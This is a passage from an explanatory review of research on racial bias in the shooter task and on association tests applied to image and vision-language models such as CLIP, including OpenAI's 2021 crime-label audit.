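| Black men | 87% | 15% | 2.22 | −0.04 |
| White men | 83% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.03 |

For the Black men, z(0.87) is 1.13 and z(0.15) is −1.04, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.05. The values in the table differ slightly because they are averages of each student's own scores.

As in the 2002 study, the students had a lower criterion for Black men. They were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, but no more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. This is possible because the students also had a higher sensitivity for Black men. Rearranging the formulas gives z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c, so a lower c raises both rates, whereas a higher d′ raises hits and reduces false alarms. The two differences added up for armed Black men and roughly cancelled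 out for unarmed Black men.

So a lower criterion for shooting Black men does not always mean that more unarmed Black men get shot. In this study, its visible effect was that students failed to shoot 17% of armed White men but only 13% of armed Black men. This is still a racial bias, but it differs from the error in Diallo's case, where police shot an unarmed man.

Race affects the criterion more consistently than it affects sensitivity. In one of the 2002 experiments, participants were about equally good at telling guns from harmless objects whether the man shown was Black or White, and only their criterion, c, differed by race. Burd and colleagues found higher sensitivity when the man was Black, as did several earlier studies that Pleskac and colleagues list. But a 2003 experiment by Greenwald and colleagues found that people had more trouble telling weapons from harmless objects when Black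 men held them.

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 shooter studies in a 2015 meta-analysis. On average, people were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black men (0.11), and had a lower threshold for shooting Black men (0.19). These effects are small. Mekawi and Bresin found no reliable overall difference in how often people shot unarmed Black and White men, although in US states with permissive gun laws people shot unarmed Black men more often.

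### Why the deadline moves the effect

Signal detection theory ignores response times, so it cannot explain why a change of 220 milliseconds in the deadline should move the race effect from speed to errors. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for many kinds of quick choice between two options, can. It assumes that a person takes in noisy evidence moment by moment and keeps a running total. The total wanders between an upper boundary for "shoot" and a lower one for "don't shoot", and the person responds when it reaches either. The model has four main quantities:

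- The drift rate is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time. A clearly visible gun gives a strong drift towards "shoot".
- The boundary separation is how much evidence the person requires before responding.
- The starting point is the person's leaning before any evidence arrives.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as moving a finger.

If the starting point is halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, the results depend only on the drift rate v and the boundary separation a:

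P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (e^(av) − 1) / (e^(av) + 1)

Pleskac and colleagues estimated an average boundary separation of 1.36 with the 850-millisecond deadline and about 1.0 with the 630-millisecond one, so people in a hurry settle for less evidence. Now suppose that the drift rate is 3 when the object fits the stereotype and 2.5 when it does not. These two rates are invented, but they show how the same difference in evidence can appear in different ways:

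| Boundary separation | Errors at drift 3 | Errors at drift 2.5 | Time at drift 3 | Time at drift 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 219 ms | 254 ms |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 151 ms | 170 ms |

With the wider boundaries, people mostly reach the right answer in the end, so weaker evidence slows them by about 35 milliseconds. When the boundaries are narrower, the delay falls to 19 milliseconds and the gap in errors nearly doubles. Missed deadlines also make differences in speed look smaller than they are, because the game does not record a time for those trials and the slowest responses drop out of the averages. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, report that participants missed the deadline on about 3% of trials when they had 850 milliseconds and about 10% when they had 630.

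### Does race change what people see?

If people shoot Black men more readily, they may be leaning towards "shoot" before they look at the object, or race may change how they interpret the object. In the diffusion model, the first would shift the starting point and the second would change the drift rate.

*Stereotypic Vision* (Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the responses of 45 Denver residents who had played the game with a 630-millisecond deadline. The drift rate was stronger when the object matched the stereotype (guns held by Black men and harmless objects held by White men). Pleskac and colleagues fitted the model to four experiments with 318 White students in total. Students started out leaning towards "shoot", as the payoffs encourage, but no more so for Black men than for White men. This is evidence against the idea that people are simply readier to shoot a Black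 man whatever he is holding. A gun produced stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man held it than when a White man did. The corresponding effect for harmless objects was smaller, and its range of plausible values included zero.

The students also required slightly more evidence before responding to Black men. Pleskac and colleagues suggest the students may have been trying to counteract their own bias. Extra caution improves accuracy, which would explain why sensitivity was higher for Black targets in several studies.

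A stronger drift could mean that the gun looks more like a gun, but Pleskac and colleagues point out that people could instead be counting the man's race as evidence in its own right, or accepting weaker signs of a gun when the man is Black. Their model cannot distinguish these possibilities. The criterion c is also hard to interpret. In one of the four experiments they blurred half of the objects, which ought to have reduced sensitivity. People missed more guns (13% instead of 9%), but they also shot fewer unarmed men (10% instead of 12%), apparently because even an unblurred phone looks a little like a gun. The effect of the blur therefore appeared in the signal detection analysis as a change in criterion. A lower c for Black men could likewise come from how people see the object rather than from a greater willingness to shoot.

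It is also uncertain whether the diffusion model fits these data. Henrich and Klauer reanalysed two of the four experiments in several ways. When they ignored how many responses had come too late, the estimates changed a good deal, which should not happen if the model is right. They concluded that the data must violate its assumptions. The drift findings are plausible, but it would be a mistake to treat the exact estimates as measurements of mental processes.

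More direct tests of perception have produced conflicting results. In 2005, Payne and colleagues let people answer twice in the weapon identification task, first in a hurry and then immediately afterwards with no time limit. The first answers were biased, but the second were almost perfect, and the few remaining errors did not depend on race. People had evidently seen the tool correctly but pressed the wrong key. In an Ohio State University press release, *whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*, Payne compares this to being tongue-tied.

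Correll and colleagues ran a similar test with the shooter task, showing each target briefly but giving people unlimited time to respond, and the racial bias remained. In another experiment, they tracked people's eye movements. When people responded to armed Black men and unarmed White men, their gaze was farther from the object, as if they needed a less clear view of it. They looked more directly at the object before responding to armed White men and unarmed Black men.

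A difference between the tasks helps reconcile these results. In Payne's task, the object appears by itself and people can see it clearly, so a stereotype has little room to affect what they see. In the shooter task, the object is a small detail in a street scene. Payne similarly says in the press release that police officers may not see an object so clearly, and that distorted perception may then contribute to their mistakes.

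Jonathan Freeman's group at Columbia University has since looked for the distortion in the brain by scanning 31 people as they saw tools after Black or White men's faces (Columbia University, *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don't Exist*, 2025). After a Black man's face, activity in regions that process objects became more like the activity that weapons produce. People whose brain activity shifted more also took longer to classify the tool correctly. Another 422 people did the task online and showed the same kind of bias.

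This is the best evidence so far that the bias reaches the visual system, but 31 people is a small sample for a correlation between individuals. Brain scans of this kind also measure blood flow, which changes over seconds, so they cannot easily show whether the visual regions were affected first or received the bias from elsewhere. Columbia Magazine's *The Psychology Behind Police Shootings* (2025) overstates the behavioral result when it reports that people frequently mistook harmless objects for weapons. The university's account describes delays of milliseconds, with errors only in some cases.

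### Police officers

In a 2007 study by Correll's group, summarised by Burd and colleagues, police officers responded faster than civilians in the shooter task and distinguished armed from unarmed men more accurately. The officers' errors showed no racial bias, but their response times did, as they were faster to shoot armed Black men and slower to clear unarmed Black men. Civilians who have practised the task show a similar pattern. Training may therefore prevent the bias from causing errors without removing it, at least when officers have enough time.

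However, studies of officers have produced mixed results. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) cites several that found a bias, one that found it only in the early trials, two that found none, and one that found a bias in favour of Black targets. The evidence is also mixed on whether officers are more or less biased than civilians.

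Their own study tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians online. The targets were White men and men whom Germans would perceive as Arab, each holding a gun, a cup or a phone, and participants had 850 milliseconds to respond. Officers and civilians both responded faster and more accurately to armed Arab men than to armed White men. Ethnicity made no significant difference to speed or errors when the men were unarmed. The students in the study by Burd and colleagues likewise made no more errors with unarmed Black men than with unarmed White men, but they took about 5 milliseconds longer to respond to the Black men. In the German study, the criterion was about 0 for Arab men and higher for White men, so participants were reluctant to see a weapon only when the man was White. Officers and civilians did not differ in this bias.

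The two groups are only loosely comparable. The officers came from police networks in southern Germany, and the civilians, more than half of them women, came from a university participant pool a year later. Stelter and colleagues also argue that the bias is not confined to a few officers, because the scores roughly follow a bell curve. That is weak evidence, since each person's score came from only 80 trials, and random error alone would produce a bell curve. The average bias is more trustworthy than any conclusion about how many officers have it.

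The targets in such studies sometimes differ in more than ethnicity. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment in which US military cadets responded faster and more accurately to armed Middle Eastern men in traditional Arab clothing, but were also more inclined to classify harmless objects in these men's hands as guns. The cadets may have been responding to the clothing as much as to the men's ethnicity.

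### Do weapons IAT scores go with shooting bias?

In a 2008 study, Jack Glaser and Eric Knowles gave people a race-weapons IAT and the shooter task. People with a stronger association between Black people and weapons tended to show more bias in the shooter task. This relationship was weaker among people who scored as motivated to avoid prejudice on other implicit tests, so the association may affect some people's decisions but not others'.

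Other evidence suggests that knowing a stereotype matters more than believing it. In the 2002 study, people's bias was unrelated to their own prejudice, but it was greater among those who thought that Black people are generally seen as dangerous in American culture. This correlation could have many causes, and the analysis was exploratory. Experiments that change people's associations are more convincing. *Priors and prejudice*, a review of research on expectations and perception, cites work in which the shooter bias was stronger in people whom researchers had led to associate Black people with danger.

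However, individual scores on these tasks are a poor basis for judging a person. In the German study, participants' shooter bias was largely unrelated to the traits and experiences that Stelter and colleagues measured, such as the motivation to suppress prejudice. Rivers adds that scores on the weapon identification task and the shooter task correspond poorly, although both tasks rest on the same theory. Both tasks reliably show an average effect of race, but someone who shows a strong bias in one may show little in the other.

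### Cesario's objection and the replies

Joseph Cesario, who co-wrote the diffusion study with Pleskac, argued in 2021 that experiments like these cannot explain racial disparities in real police shootings. Participants in the shooter task know almost nothing except a man's race and what he is holding. An officer usually knows why someone called the police, and can see how the suspect behaves and whether he obeys instructions. If officers rely mainly on this information, race might have a large effect in the task but hardly any in real encounters. The task also makes Black and White men identical in behaviour and equally likely to be armed, so it leaves out any differences between real encounters that might contribute to the disparities.

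Defenders of the task reply that an experiment should keep the men's behaviour the same, because otherwise nobody could tell whether participants were reacting to race or to behaviour. This answers part of the objection. The task can show that race influences a judgement where it should play no role, but Cesario is right that nobody can convert a gap of three percentage points in a game into a number of deaths.

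Another reply is that race may affect the information officers receive. Lundberg and colleagues cite the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor. Gates, who was 59 and walked with a cane, came home to find his front door jammed, and a neighbor reported a possible burglary. We do not know whether the neighbor would have called about a White man. But if race influences who gets reported, an officer who trusts the report will pass the bias on, even if he would show none in the shooter task.

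Researchers have also tested whether the race effect persists when the task includes more information. Correll's group found that it disappeared when the men stood in dangerous-looking neighborhoods, because people then shot White men more readily too. Pleskac and colleagues found a different effect of the neighborhood in each of three experiments. In the two larger ones, with 116 and 108 students, dangerous scenes weakened the race effect on errors in one and left it unchanged in the other. Background scenes are also a poor substitute for the information in a dispatcher's report.

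Some studies use more realistic simulations. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, covers nine studies that tested decisions to shoot with videos, virtual reality or live fire. Accurate decisions were associated with efficient use of the eyes. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased the share of their gaze on his hand from 18% to 71%. The one study of officers that Stelter and colleagues cite for a bias in favor of Black suspects also used life-size video scenarios. That result supports Cesario's doubts about applying the button-pressing task to police work, although officers who know researchers are watching may take more care with Black suspects than they would on patrol.

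## Association tests on image and text embeddings

Researchers adapted the IAT for machines before any of the other human tests. The IAT compares how strongly two groups are associated with two sets of attributes, and any measure of association works for this comparison. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the cosine similarity between word embeddings. The embeddings came from GloVe, which had represented each word as 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in 840 billion words of web text.

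For the race test, Caliskan and colleagues took the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the original IAT. They dropped some Black names that were too rare in the web text, and an equal number of White names. The White names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41, compared with 1.17 for the 26 students in the 1998 experiment. The embeddings showed associations in the same direction as people's in all eight IATs the team tried to replicate, which would happen once in 256 attempts if the directions were random. None of the eight tests was about crime, and the race score, like the students' score, cannot distinguish a link with crime from general dislike.

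### The formula, worked with four faces

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same formula to pictures. Each face first gets a score of its own:

s = mean similarity to attribute set A − mean similarity to attribute set B

The effect size d then compares the two groups of faces:

d = (mean s in group X − mean s in group Y) / standard deviation of s over all the faces

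Suppose group X is two Black faces, group Y is two White faces, set A is weapons and set B is tools. The similarities here are invented:

| Face | Mean similarity to weapons | Mean similarity to tools | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Black 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| White 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| White 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

The Black faces average 0.03 and the White faces average 0, so the gap is 0.03. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.018, which makes d about 1.7. Because d measures the gap between the groups, it would be the same if every face were 0.10 closer to tools, even though all four faces would then be closer to tools than to weapons.

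A permutation test shows how often chance would produce a gap this large. It ignores the race labels, splits the four faces into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculates the gap each time. There are six ways to do this, and only the real grouping gives a gap of 0.03, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With two faces per group, the result can therefore never be significant, however large the gap. With six faces per group, there are 924 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. For larger sets, *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) used 10,000 random splits instead of all of them.

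This p-value comes from shuffling only which faces belong to which group. The model and the pictures of weapons and tools stay the same, so the p-value does not show whether other weapons or another model would give the same result. It also does not show whether the difference between the groups is due to race. If all the White faces came from brighter photographs, the brightness alone could make the p-value tiny.

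There is some evidence that this happens. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) links many of the associations in the early layers of image models, including those with skin tone and body weight, to simple features such as pixel brightness. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports significant associations even in an untrained network with random weights, and concludes that some of its results are probably false positives.

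Steed and Caliskan checked for false positives by shuffling the flower, insect, pleasant and unpleasant pictures into 1,000 random groupings. Of these, 1.2% were significant at the 1% level, close to the 1% expected by chance. But shuffling mixes the bright pictures with the dark ones, so this check could not have caught a consistent difference between the original sets. Running the test on an untrained network can catch such a difference and takes very little compute.

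### Weapons and faces in image-only models

Steed and Caliskan tested two models that had learned from 1.2 million web pictures without using any labels. One, iGPT, predicts the next pixel of a picture. The other, SimCLRv2, learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They used the pictures from the human race-weapons IAT, with six faces a group and seven pictures each of weapons and tools. In both models, the Black faces were relatively closer to the weapons:

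| Pictures of weapons and tools | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original IAT pictures | d = 0.86, p = 0.07 | d = 1.38, p < 0.01 |
| Modernised set | d = 0.88, p = 0.06 | d = 1.28, p = 0.01 |

Steed and Caliskan made the modernised set because the original included items such as a cutlass and a Walkman. The agreement between the two rows is reassuring, but the number of faces is small. The iGPT result counts as significant only because they accept p-values up to 0.1. This version of iGPT also shrinks every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces a revolver to little more than a dark blotch. I would not put much weight on the iGPT result until someone has repeated the test with pale weapons and dark tools.

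The results depend on the choice of faces. In the ordinary race test, with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, both models placed the six Black faces closer to the pleasant pictures (d = −0.62 and −0.57), but neither result was significant. With another set of 40 faces per group, iGPT showed the opposite association (d = 1.16, p < 0.001).

Steed and Caliskan report that eight of their 15 tests matched human biases in at least one model. Their p-values are one-sided, so a result in the opposite direction to the one expected could not count as significant. Regardless of significance, the models' results match the human results in sign in 17 of the 28 comparisons that have a human result, where chance would give 14. However, 11 of the 28 are significant at the 10% level, where chance would give about three, and none of the reversed results would have been significant in a test of the opposite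 direction. The models evidently learned some associations that people have, but the match is much less close than it was for words.

The way a model learns also affects the result. Sirotkin and colleagues ran Steed and Caliskan's collection of 39 tests on 11 models with the same architecture and training pictures. A model that had learned to detect rotated pictures had no significant associations at the 1% level, while the models that had learned by contrasting pictures had between 8 and 12. A score therefore doesn't simply reflect the culture that produced the pictures. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) finds that the training data matter too.

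### Adding words

An image-only model has no embedding for the word "criminal", so testing crime labels requires a model that handles both pictures and text. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) tested two early ones, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, with 10,228 images. These models process a sentence and a picture together, so the embedding of "lawyer" can change with the person in the picture. Ross and colleagues used this to test whether a picture that contradicts a stereotype, such as a woman working as a lawyer, weakens the association. They found that it mostly did not, and concluded that the associations came largely from language.

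Their results for race were erratic. In a test of the angry Black woman stereotype, effect sizes ranged from −0.50 to 1.13, depending on the model and on whether the test used the embedding of a single word, a whole sentence, or a word within its sentence.

Because CLIP encodes pictures and text separately, the experiment with contradicting pictures won't work on it, and the conclusion that language dominates may not hold for it. But the formula suits CLIP well because CLIP embeds faces and words in the same space. Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) make this argument in *Multi-Modal Bias* and use pictures as the groups and words as the attributes. For models without separate embeddings, they replace cosine similarity with the model's probability that a picture and a text match.

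In the CLIP results, "terrorist" was the closest word to the pictures of Arab people, and "undocumented" was the closest to the pictures of Mexican people. The pictures came from keyword searches on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so clothing and surroundings may have contributed to these associations as much as faces did.

### So-B-IT and its crime words

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested crime words on faces. Their list, So-B-IT, contains 374 words in categories such as occupation, religion and criminal justice. They put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a felon", and compared it with faces from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of people from seven racial groups. Their score for a word and a group is:

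score = (mean similarity for the group − mean similarity for everyone else) / standard deviation over all the faces

They applied this to OpenCLIP, a CLIP-style model that other researchers had trained on a public collection of two billion images with captions. For five of the groups, the criminal justice words with the highest scores were:

| Group | Word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
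| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| White | psychopath | 0.32 |
| Latino or Hispanic | gang-related | 0.20 |

If the similarities are normally distributed, a random Black face has about a 60% chance of being closer to "felon" than a random face from the other groups. For Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist", the chance is nearly 80%.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 100 faces closest to each caption. That is about a thousandth of the collection, and a modest difference in averages has a large effect so far out in the tail. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.37 would make Black faces about 36% of the top 100, although they are only about a seventh of the collection. The top-100 result is relevant to anyone who uses CLIP to search for photographs, but it is not separate evidence, because it measures the same association in another way.

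A word can rank first for a group in the table of top words even if the model doesn't associate it with that group. The highest-scoring political word for Black people was "populist", at −0.07, which means Black faces were slightly further from it than other faces were. Among the crime words, "psychopath" for White people scored almost as high as "felon" for Black people. Hamidieh and colleagues write that the model flags minority groups as dangerous, and the evidence is strong for "terrorist". But testing whether the model links Black people with crime more strongly than it does White people would require comparing the two groups' scores for the same words.

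The score also lacks the IAT's second set of attributes. If one group's photographs are closer to captions in general, that group will score higher on both "felon" and "pianist". Subtracting each face's similarity to a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a person", would correct for this.

FairFace's photographs come from Flickr and are not matched, so lighting, expression and sharpness may differ between the groups. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that only the model's bias can explain the associations, since each picture contains nothing but a face.

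### Why equal effect sizes do not mean equal bias

The IAT's D score is measured relative to the spread of one person's response times, while d is measured relative to the spread among the faces. The two scores look more alike than they are because neither can go much above 2.

The human figures in these papers are usually the average difference divided by the spread among people, rather than D scores. In the study by Axt and colleagues, the race-weapons IAT had an average D of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.40 between individuals, which gives an effect size of 0.8. The human figure of 1.0 that Steed and Caliskan list for the weapons test is also an effect size of this kind. They warn that readers can compare it with the models' figures in sign but not in magnitude, so SimCLRv2's 1.38 does not mean that the model is more biased than people.

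Two models with equal effect sizes can behave very differently. Suppose a second model gives the four faces scores a tenth as large: 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001. Its d is still 1.7, because the gap and the spread are both a tenth as large. But a zero-shot classifier multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax. If the labels were "weapon" and "tool", the first model's gap of 0.03 would make the odds of "weapon" about 20 times (e^3) as high for a typical Black face as for a typical White one. The second model's gap of 0.003 would make them 1.35 times as high.

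The effect size d also depends on the photographs. Suppose the Black faces scored 0.09 and −0.03, and the White faces 0.06 and −0.06. The gap is still 0.03, but d drops to about 0.5 because the scores within each group now vary more. Portraits with the same pose and background will therefore tend to give larger effect sizes than snapshots, even if the gap is the same. Researchers who compare models should use the same faces for all of them and report the raw gap alongside d.

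### What has no counterpart in a model

The embedding association test does not time responses or use conflicting pairings, so it avoids several of the IAT's faults. Practice with one pairing cannot interfere with the next, skill at switching between rules does not affect the result, and a model like CLIP cannot fake it. But the IAT's reason for measuring associations indirectly does not apply to CLIP, because CLIP's labels come from the same similarities that the test measures.

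In the weapon identification task, researchers try to separate people's controlled responses from their automatic leanings. CLIP has no controlled responses to separate out, and the nearest equivalent is an adjustment that developers make after training. Hamidieh and colleagues tested four models, including a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. This version did show less gender bias, but it had the most racial bias of the four and linked "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men even more strongly than the original CLIP did.

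Embedding association tests also have no population of test-takers. The sample consists of faces or words, as Caliskan and colleagues point out. Adding a thousand faces would make the result more precise for the model being tested, but the test would still cover only one model.

The word "implicit" probably doesn't mean much when applied to CLIP. Psychologists have used it for associations that work automatically, for associations people do not know they have, and for anything measured without asking about it directly. Everything CLIP does is automatic, so the first sense doesn't separate these associations from the rest of its behavior. The second sense requires self-knowledge that could be incomplete, and CLIP cannot report attitudes that test results could contradict. Only the third sense fits, and it describes the test rather than the model.

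"Implicit" is also a doubtful description of the bias of the people whose text a model learned from. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that Caliskan and colleagues' test mixes explicit and implicit bias. That seems right, since web text contains plenty of open prejudice as well as patterns its writers never noticed.

Language models can at least answer questions about themselves, so their test results can be compared with their self-reports. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 of them to sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest". Because the models have no genuine response times, Andric based the score on how often they chose each category. The average score was 0.87 out of 1.

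Andric keeps the name IAT, partly because people recognise it, but says that the scores reflect explicit associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes. One could even argue that a model that sorts "greedy" under self-interest has simply understood the word. The scores did not significantly predict whether the models made altruistic choices (r = 0.22), although 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For CLIP, "association in the embeddings" is a more accurate name than "implicit bias".

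### The dispute over giving human tests to AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their target is mainly the use of personality and intelligence tests on language models, though the argument is general. Psychologists fit a test to a particular population, and its scores have their usual meaning only there. A simple version of the model behind such tests is:

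answer to item i = α_i + λ_i × trait + noise

Here α_i is the item's baseline, and λ_i measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If λ_i is large for people and close to zero for language models, an answer that is strong evidence of the trait in a person is almost no evidence of it in a model. Measurement invariance requires, among other things, that α_i and λ_i be the same in both groups. Estimating λ_i requires many test-takers who differ in the trait, so a single CLIP model is not enough.

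Sühr and colleagues also argue that many such studies could hardly have failed. People's average personality scores are usually near the middle of a five-point scale, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can look human once the researcher reverses the scoring of negatively worded items. The word-embedding tests avoid this criticism because they could easily have failed, yet they produced eight matches out of eight. The image tests did much worse, with 17 matching signs out of 28.

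*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well questionnaires on racism, sexism and morality work on 17 language models. The racism questionnaire includes the statement that Black people could be as well off as White people if they tried harder. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. But reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers a lot, and Llama 3.1 8B kept the same answer on only 28% of the racism items. Racism and sexism scores had a correlation of 0.47 across the models, much as theories about people predict.

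Jung and colleagues then asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to people who were moving to large US cities and differed only in race. Models with lower racism scores tended to show more bias, suggesting better-off neighbourhoods to White users than to Black ones. The questionnaires agreed with each other, as they should, but were misleading about behaviour, and a test that ranks models in the wrong order on a realistic task is worse than no test. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about race trigger the caution that developers train into these models, while a request for housing advice does not. There was only one such task for racism, and another might have given a different result.

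Lin accepts most of these criticisms but wants to repair the tests. Lin recommends that researchers keep the theoretical core of what they are measuring, remove wording that makes sense only for people, and tie the test to outputs they can observe. They must then show from scratch that the adapted test is reliable and valid. Lin also advises naming tests cautiously, because people easily assume that two measures with the same name measure the same thing.

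Lin requires measurement invariance for comparing models with people. This requirement may also apply to comparing several models, but it does not apply to a claim about a single model, such as "Black faces are closer to 'felon' than White faces are in this model."

The two positions are closer than they seem. Sühr and colleagues also want measures built for models, and they point out that researchers can run experiments on models that psychologists cannot run on people. An embedding association test already meets Lin's demand for observable outputs, because CLIP outputs similarities. Using a formula from the IAT does not make the test a measure of prejudice, but I think it can validly measure associations in the embeddings if researchers match the faces and vary the captions.

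Some problems with testing language models cannot arise with CLIP. It does not state opinions and, unless someone alters it after training, it has not been trained to respond cautiously to direct questions. The order of the labels also has no effect, because CLIP computes a separate similarity for each one. As with language models, however, results are sensitive to wording, and scores need to be checked against what a system does in use.

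Finding a proper sample of models is difficult for CLIP-style models, as it is for language models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, many of them built on the same few base models. CLIP-style models also share training datasets and starting points, so testing ten of them may yield far fewer than ten independent observations.

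## OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP with crime labels

Embedding association tests measure similarities without making the model choose a label. OpenAI ran the first test in which CLIP could choose a crime label for a face. Radford and colleagues included it in the paper that introduced CLIP, and OpenAI researchers published the results again in a longer audit later in 2021. They used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, the same collection that Hamidieh and colleagues later used for their crime words, and offered CLIP 21 labels for each one:

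- 14 combinations of race and gender, such as "Black woman" and "Indian man", for FairFace's seven racial groups and two genders
- three crime labels: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"
- four animal labels: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"

They counted only the highest-scoring label for each photograph. The animal labels had a precedent in Google Photos, which had recognised African American faces as gorillas, according to *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), the paper that introduced the photographs.

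### Results by gender and race

A crime label won for 16.5% of the male images and 9.8% of the female ones. The rates by race were as follows, with the last column adding the other two:

| Group | Crime label won | Animal label won | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
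| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP assigned crime labels to White faces about one and a half times as often as to Black faces. With roughly 1,400 images per group, the gap of 8.5 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the test measured the stereotype of the Black criminal, this result would suggest that CLIP associates crime more strongly with White people than with Black people.

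People who cite the test often leave out that CLIP gave crime labels to White faces more often than to Black faces. For example, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) says that CLIP has misclassified Black faces as "gorilla" or "thief". That is true, but readers are unlikely to gather from it that only the animal labels went to Black faces most often.

The table also doesn't show that CLIP links crime with White people more than with Black people, because the animal labels competed with the crime labels. Without the animal labels, every face with a crime label would have kept it, since removing a losing label doesn't change the winner. The faces with animal labels would have moved to either a crime label or a race-and-gender label. The crime rate would therefore have been between 16.4% and 30.8% for Black faces, and between 24.9% and 30.4% for White faces. These ranges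 overlap, so we can't tell from the table which group would have had the higher rate.

### What happened when OpenAI added "child"

Young people did worst in the test. About 18% of the images of people under 20 received a crime label, and about 14% received an animal label. Radford and colleagues then ran the test again with "child" as a 22nd label. Their table by age combines the crime and animal labels:

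| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

For everyone under 20 together, the rate fell from about 32.3% to 8.7%, according to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model.

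Adding the new label didn't change any child's similarity to "thief", and counting only the top label for each image ignores how close the other labels' scores were. The 35.0% for ages 3 to 9 therefore mostly reflects the lack of a good label for a small child in the original list. It isn't evidence that CLIP strongly associates small children with crime or apes.

The race-and-gender labels fit children poorly because they described men and women. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) provide some evidence for this in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*. They had a CLIP model choose between "a photo of a person" and captions that specified a gender. The model chose the plain caption 59.0% of the time for boys aged 3 to 9, compared with 26.7% for males of all ages. When the alternatives specified an age range instead, it chose the plain caption less than 1% of the time for children under 10. CLIP's embeddings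 evidently reflect a young child's age much more clearly than the child's gender, so CLIP may choose other labels for children when the list includes genders but no ages.

If a user later writes a list with "thief" but not "child", CLIP will again assign crime labels to photographs of children. The age effect could also have influenced the results by race if some groups' photographs included more children than others. For the list with "child", Radford and colleagues report rates only by age, so we cannot tell how much the racial gaps changed.

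### Race names compete with crime labels

The list's second problem directly affects the racial comparison. A crime label has to beat all 14 race-and-gender labels. If CLIP gives a face a very high similarity to "Black man", "criminal" is unlikely to win, even if CLIP strongly associates the face with crime. If no race label fits a face well, "criminal" can win with a lower similarity. As in the earlier example with "doctor", one group's faces can be closer to "criminal" while another group's receive the label. The crime rate therefore depends on both how close a group's faces are to the crime words and how well the race labels fit them.

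CLIP seems to recognise White faces as White less readily than it recognises other groups. In a separate test, Radford and colleagues found that it classified race correctly for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of faces from the other six groups combined. Wolfe and Caliskan tested their model with the caption "a photo of a person" alongside captions that named a race. The caption without a race was the best match for 47.9% of White faces, about 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or fewer of the faces in each of the Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups.

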